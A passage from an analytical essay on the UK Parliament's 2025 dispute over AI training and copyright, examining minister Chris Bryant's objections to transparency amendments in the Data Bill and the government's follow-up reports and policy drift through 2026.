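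In a Lords speech available on Westminster Brief, a peer proposed adding a disclosure duty to the 1988 Act, with an exemption for works that a developer had licensed. A developer that already obeyed the law would therefore have had little to report.

A transparency duty therefore resolves Bryant's paradox only for the clauses on transparency. Clause 135 would have made new law, because it covered copying abroad, but Bryant was inconsistent about it. In February he told Whittingdale that Kidron's amendments "do change copyright law". In May he said that new clause 2, the counterpart of clause 135, "basically says that people should comply with the law".

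The government also struggled to meet Bryant's test. It had called the law disputed in its consultation paper, and Bryant had agreed in February that new legislation would be necessary. On 7 May Spencer asked for a formal written statement that copyright law protects creative works from use by AI, because the consultation had "muddied the waters". Bryant replied that he had already said so several times. Ministers were therefore saying that the law was clear and that it needed to change, although Bryant had told his critics they could not say both. The same distinction would have resolved the apparent contradiction in both sides' positions.

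On 10 June Bryant held up the relevant chapter of the 1988 Act and told MPs that copyright owners, not the government, take infringers to court. His account strengthened the case for disclosure, because owners need evidence before they can sue. According to figures the Liberal Democrats cited in that debate, 77 per cent of authors did not know whether anyone had used their work to train AI. Craft told MPs about a constituent, Susan, who believed that Meta had used 32 of her books without her consent and said it felt as if somebody had come into her house and stolen her things.

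Bryant had acknowledged part of the problem on 14 May. He said that Getty Images could afford to go to court but an individual artist was in a different position, and that this gave him "some sympathy" with 49B.

### Nothing for months

Dinenage told Bryant on 14 May that developers were scraping copyright works as she spoke, some while pretending to negotiate licences with the owners. He replied that 49B would not stop them: "It would do nothing today, or indeed for a considerable number of months."

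Bryant was right about the timing and right that his critics had no quicker remedy. He invited Wishart to write to him if he could think of one. Wishart said transparency could perhaps begin within a few weeks, but that was hardly realistic for rules that had to cover every kind of creative work and every large developer.

But every new law takes time to start, and Spencer found it "astounding" that the delay was the minister's main criticism. The delay should be compared with the government's own offer, which on 14 May was an assessment and a report within 12 months. In the same time, 49B would have produced draft rules for developers. John McDonnell, a Labour backbencher, had warned a week earlier that parts of the news industry would no longer exist by then. Dinenage quoted Bryant's argument back at him on 10 June, when he was offering the same assessment and report in nine months.

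A disclosure duty can also change behaviour before it takes effect, because a developer that expects to have to disclose its sources next year has a reason to license them this year. Wishart made a similar point on 14 May, when he said transparency would make the legal risk of infringement too great. It is hard to know how strong the effect would have been.

The argument about delay became stronger as the Lords gave up the six-month deadline in the original clauses and settled for the draft bill in amendment 49F.

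### One Act and the next

Bryant made a constitutional argument against 49F, which required a draft bill. On 3 June he said that he could not think of any Bill in history that had dictated the contents of a later one. He argued that no Parliament can bind its successor, and that one session cannot bind the next. He also asked who would decide whether the draft met the requirement to "make provision for enforcement" if somebody thought its provisions too weak.

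Dinenage said Bryant was "dancing on the head of a pin", because all legislation binds those who come later in some way. Spencer added on 10 June that the amendment left ministers free to choose how transparency should work.

There was a recent precedent in section 16 of the European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018, which gave the Secretary of State six months to publish a draft bill on environmental principles and listed what the draft had to contain, including a public body with powers of enforcement. A clause of this kind obliges a minister to publish a text. Parliament can then rewrite or ignore the text, and can repeal the obligation at any time, so the clause does not bind a future Parliament.

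Bryant's practical question was better, because a court would be reluctant to judge whether a draft bill was good enough. But that makes amendment 49F weak rather than dangerous. He also said that publishing a draft bill first would take longer than going straight to a real one. That is true if the government would otherwise have introduced a bill promptly, but he would not give a date for one.

By June, Bryant had opposed putting detailed rules in the Act because the policy was not ready. He had also opposed a power to make rules later, because Parliament could not amend them, and a deadline for a draft bill, because one Act should not dictate another. Each objection had some merit, but together they left the creative industries with only reports and the government's assurance that legislation would follow. The Conservative Sir Julian Smith told him on 3 June that the industries wanted "a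 hook within this Bill".

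## The promised later legislation and what followed

Ministers made two separate promises about AI legislation, which MPs often confused. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the new government's programme, ministers promised to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for companies developing the most powerful AI models. Baroness Jones repeated that commitment in the Lords. It concerned the safety of a small number of advanced systems, not the use of books and songs to train them. Bryant's promise was about copyright, which he said would need its own law.

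Plans to legislate on copyright and on AI safety were easy to confuse because the same ministers answered questions about both. On 25 June 2025, six days after the Bill became law, Whittingdale asked when the government would bring forward legislative proposals on AI. Bryant replied, "As soon as we have legislative proposals on AI, we will introduce them," which could have applied to either subject. Whittingdale then turned to copyright licensing, and Victoria Collins asked about an international AI safety agency (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

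### How firmly Bryant promised a copyright bill

Bryant was most definite at second reading on 12 February, when he told MPs that "there will have to be legislation change" and that a single stand-alone Bill would be the better way to do it, according to Parallel Parliament. A few minutes earlier he had been more tentative about the form, saying "I would have thought that it will look like a full, stand-alone Bill." Kyle, his Secretary of State, had said only that legislation was likely.

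Bryant also suggested that the bill might include parts of the Kidron clauses and articles 18 and 20 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which the previous government had helped to draft but never brought into UK law. Those articles apply well beyond AI. They entitle authors and performers to fair payment, and let them claim more if a work earns far more than expected when they signed the contract.

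Wishart asked whether Bryant wanted MPs to set the Kidron clauses aside for "a Bill that might come in the future". Bryant said no, and explained that the government first needed a concrete idea of what transparency should look like. No such Bill has followed so far.

By 14 May, Bryant was no longer discussing what a bill would contain and could not say when one would come. "I wish I could give my hon. Friend a timeline," he told a Labour colleague, in a debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament. When Billington asked him to commit to enforceable obligations, he promised only to give transparency priority in the government's work. She then asked for interim measures or guidance, and he said he did not know what such measures would look like without legislation. Three weeks later, he thought working groups might produce "interim voluntary arrangements".

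On 3 June an MP asked Bryant for a timetable. According to Westminster Brief, he replied "As soon as possible", and added that other legislation was competing for time and that he was not the Leader of the House, the minister who manages the parliamentary timetable. Kyle had sounded more committed on 22 May, when he gave MPs his "personal commitment" to work on the issue and said he would propose legislation "as soon as I can". But he too said that the timetable was up to the Leader of the House.

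None of this legally bound the government. Ministers could be embarrassed if the promised bill never arrived, but no court would order them to introduce it. Rachael Maskell, a Labour MP, told Kyle that she took "a word spoken at the Dispatch Box as a commitment", in the debate of 22 May on Westminster Brief. Even if it was a commitment, ministers had given no date and no firm contents for the bill, so MPs had little to hold them to. Bryant acknowledged that there was no date, so MPs who voted with him in June knew that they were relying on an intention.

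### The retreat from the opt-out

In February Whittingdale asked Bryant to confirm that ministers would not create the copyright exception unless owners had a workable technical way to reserve their rights. He "completely and utterly" agreed and called this "our settled view".

He also accepted that no such means existed. He said that using a robots.txt file effectively wiped a person from the internet and that many people found it too technical. He hoped for a form of digital fingerprinting that would let a songwriter, for example, mark a song as unavailable for training, or available for a fee. He thought this could lead to the licensing of "60%, 70% or 80%", presumably of the works that developers use.

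The pledge protected copyright owners from the exception if nobody invented a workable opt-out. In that case, the government could keep the pledge by leaving the law unchanged. Because the pledge only restricted one of the government's options, it did not help copyright owners discover what developers had already copied.

Kyle dropped his support for the opt-out on 22 May 2025. When a Labour MP asked him to confirm "once and for all" that the government had abandoned it, he spoke only of his own change of mind. The government did not formally give up its preference for the opt-out until March 2026.

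By then, the consultation had made the government's preference for an exception with an opt-out hard to defend. The government received 11,520 responses, which about 80 officials read without using AI. According to its progress statement of December 2025, 88 per cent of those who used the online survey wanted developers to need a licence in every case, and 7 per cent wanted no change to the law. Only 3 per cent chose the government's preferred option, and 0.5 per cent chose a broad exception without an opt-out.

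Most responses came from creators and their industries, and more than 3,000 used template letters or survey answers supplied by campaigns, so these figures do not measure public opinion. Most technology companies and AI developers favoured one of the two exceptions. The government had presented the opt-out as a compromise, but hardly any respondents outside the technology sector wanted it. Bryant had told MPs on 3 June that the responses were "much more diverse" than people presumed. That may have been true of the detail, but on the main question 95 per cent of the online responses opposed any new exception.

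### Working groups announced three times

Ministers expected talks between developers and the creative industries to produce the policy for a later bill. On 12 February Bryant announced that the government had set up two working groups the previous week, with members from both sides. One would start work on transparency the following week, and the other would apparently look at rights reservation. Bryant promised to "be transparent about the transparency working groups" when Onwurah asked who was in them.

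On 14 May Bryant promised to set up two working parties once the Bill had passed, and on 22 May Kyle said he was "now setting up" a series of expert groups. Neither explained what had happened to the groups announced in February. The government did not mention those groups in its progress statement, although it described its other meetings with the two industries in some detail.

Those meetings began with ministerial roundtables, two in July 2025 and one in September. Four technical groups followed, with more than 50 members between them. The group on wider support for creative workers met on 24 November and the group on technical standards on 25 November. The transparency group met on 2 December and the licensing group on 4 December. Almost ten months earlier, in February, Bryant had said that a transparency group would start within a week.

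The transparency group was to explore what legal duties might include, and the government gave summaries of training data and disclosures about crawlers as examples. The Lords had voted for detailed versions of both in January. The group might have improved on them, for instance by working out how duties should differ between a large developer and a small one. Bryant had told MPs on 14 May that he would struggle to hold talks with the two sides until he had "the Data Bill out of the way". The technical groups did not meet until five months after the Bill passed, which weakens his argument that the Bill was the obstacle.

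Ministers also convened the cross-party group that Bryant had offered in June. MPs met in October and peers in November.

### The duties in the Act

Sections 135 to 137 of the Act contain the government's concessions on copyright. They have the same numbers as three of the Kidron clauses, but they impose duties on the Secretary of State, not on developers.

Section 135 requires an economic impact assessment of the consultation's four options. It must cover the effects on copyright owners and AI developers, including individuals and small businesses. Section 136 requires the Secretary of State to report on the use of copyright works in AI development. The report must "consider and make proposals" on five subjects, including disclosure by developers and enforcement by a regulator, and must take account of AI systems developed abroad. Section 137 requires a progress statement.

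The government met all three deadlines. The progress statement was due within six months, and the government issued it three days early, on 15 December 2025 (DLA Piper, 2026). The other two documents were due within nine months, beginning on 19 June 2025 (Wilkins, 2026, *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament*). The government published both on 18 March 2026, the last day allowed.

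Parliament therefore received the items for which the Act set a deadline. But the Act does not require ministers to carry out their proposals or introduce a bill, whereas Amendment 49F would at least have required a draft bill.

### The March 2026 report

Fairhurst (2026), in *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published*, observed that the section 136 report also appeared to be the government's response to the consultation, or at least its "current thinking". In the report, the government said that the opt-out was "no longer the government's preferred way forward", but it chose no other option. It found no consensus on how to meet its objectives and said it would not reform copyright law until it was confident that the changes would work.

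The UK Government's proposals on the five subjects were as follows.

| Subject in section 136 | Proposal in March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Technical measures and standards | Support tools developed by the market and keep the need for regulation under review |
| Effect of copyright on developers' access to data | Gather more evidence and consider other approaches |
| Disclosure by developers | Monitor other countries' rules and develop best practice with industry |
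| Licensing | Do not intervene at this stage |
| Enforcement | Look for barriers, and consider regulatory oversight if legislation is introduced |

On systems trained abroad, the government proposed to keep watching developments and court rulings. All of these were proposals in the ordinary sense, though most were for further work. Parliament had not specified that they should be for changing the law, so the government could say that it had done what section 136 required.

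The report's treatment of transparency is its most disappointing part, given what ministers said in 2025. Kyle had called transparency "essential and immutable", and Bryant had called it essential to licensing. In the report the government agreed that transparency helped owners to assert their rights, but proposed voluntary best practice, which might inform "any future potential legislation". Bryant had complained in February 2025 that not enough work had been done abroad. A year later the EU and parts of the United States had introduced disclosure rules, and the government treated the need to study them as a reason to wait.

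The government proposed to remove the copyright protection that works created entirely by a computer have had since 1988, unless evidence emerged that it was useful. Works that people make with help from AI would stay protected. On 3 June, Bryant had cited the ownership of AI-generated material as one of the questions that Parliament should settle together with disclosure. His successors came close to settling the ownership question but left disclosure open. The government also proposed to explore options, including a new personality right, for addressing imitations of a person's voice or face, which it called digital replicas.

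The economics offered a better case for caution. In its impact assessment, the UK Government gave only an illustration of the likely costs and benefits and listed areas where it needed more evidence. It said in the accompanying report that it did not know whether copyright reform would attract much AI investment to Britain. So Bryant had been right that the government was not ready to choose between the four options. But this uncertainty counts mainly against the exceptions, because the case for them rested on attracting developers. It counts less against a transparency duty, which was meant to help copyright owners enforce existing law.

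The courts had not settled the matter either. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court ruled on 4 November 2025 that the model itself was not an infringing copy, as Getty had argued it was. Getty had dropped many of its most interesting claims during the trial, as DLA Piper noted, so the judge did not decide whether training a model on copyright works in Britain infringes copyright.

### After Bryant

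During the debate of 3 June 2025, one MP predicted that the ministers would "be promoted before this new Bill comes to pass". Bryant left both his posts on 6 September 2025 to become Minister of State for Trade, and Ian Murray took over both. Kyle moved to the business department in the same reshuffle, so neither Bryant nor Kyle was in charge of the policy when the technical groups met. Bryant joined the Cabinet on 20 July 2026 as Northern Ireland Secretary under the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham.

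In his last months in the job, Bryant had put some hope in a Creative Content Exchange, a planned marketplace for licensing digitised creative material. On 25 June 2025 Whittingdale complained that the government had included it in a plan without consultation, and worried that ministers might impose a licensing scheme by law. Bryant called him "Eeyore-ish" and said the exchange was at an early stage but could bring more licensing and pay. In March 2026 the government was still proposing to assess how the exchange might help.

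A disclosure law was no closer by the summer of 2026. Phelan's *Protect creators' rights*, a parliamentary petition for a statutory duty on developers, passed 10,000 signatures, the threshold for a government response. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade replied on 27 August 2026 that officials were considering what information would be useful to creators and what developers could reasonably provide, and that this work would inform whether government had any role. Bryant had given his first transparency group much the same task 18 months earlier, when he asked what would be "effective and proportionate".

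In House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), a letter to Murray dated 13 October, Dinenage asked which minister and department now led on AI and copyright after changes to the structure of government. She wrote that the government had "yet to set out what regulatory action it intends to take". Almost 16 months after Royal Assent, no copyright bill had appeared. Ministers had planned to consult on digital replicas in the summer, but Dinenage was still asking when the consultation would start. She also asked whether an interim report on labelling AI-generated content would arrive that autumn as planned.

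The 2024 promise on powerful AI systems had made slightly more progress. Kanishka Narayan, who in July 2026 became the first AI minister of Cabinet rank, would not commit to a bill. In a letter of 23 September to the chair of the Commons business committee, Narayan (2026) said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". A few weeks later the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the clause would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require them to test their models, with penalties for refusal. The clause could cover a developer if, for example, an energy company relied on its model.

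Smith, writing to criticise the clause, objected that it was introduced at the last substantive stage for amendments and would get little scrutiny. Bryant and Kyle had made a similar complaint in 2025 about adding rules for AI developers to a bill on another subject. Kyle had also warned MPs not to "kid ourselves" that Britain could regulate beyond its borders. Security testing fits more naturally in a cyber security bill than copyright does in a data bill, but the government was now willing to add rules for AI developers to a bill on another subject and to regulate beyond Britain's borders, both of which its ministers had argued against.

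Other parliamentarians wanted a fuller law. Rijo (2026) reported on 3 October, in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*, that a human rights committee of MPs and peers had made 20 recommendations, including a duty on developers to check their systems for harm. The government had two months to reply.
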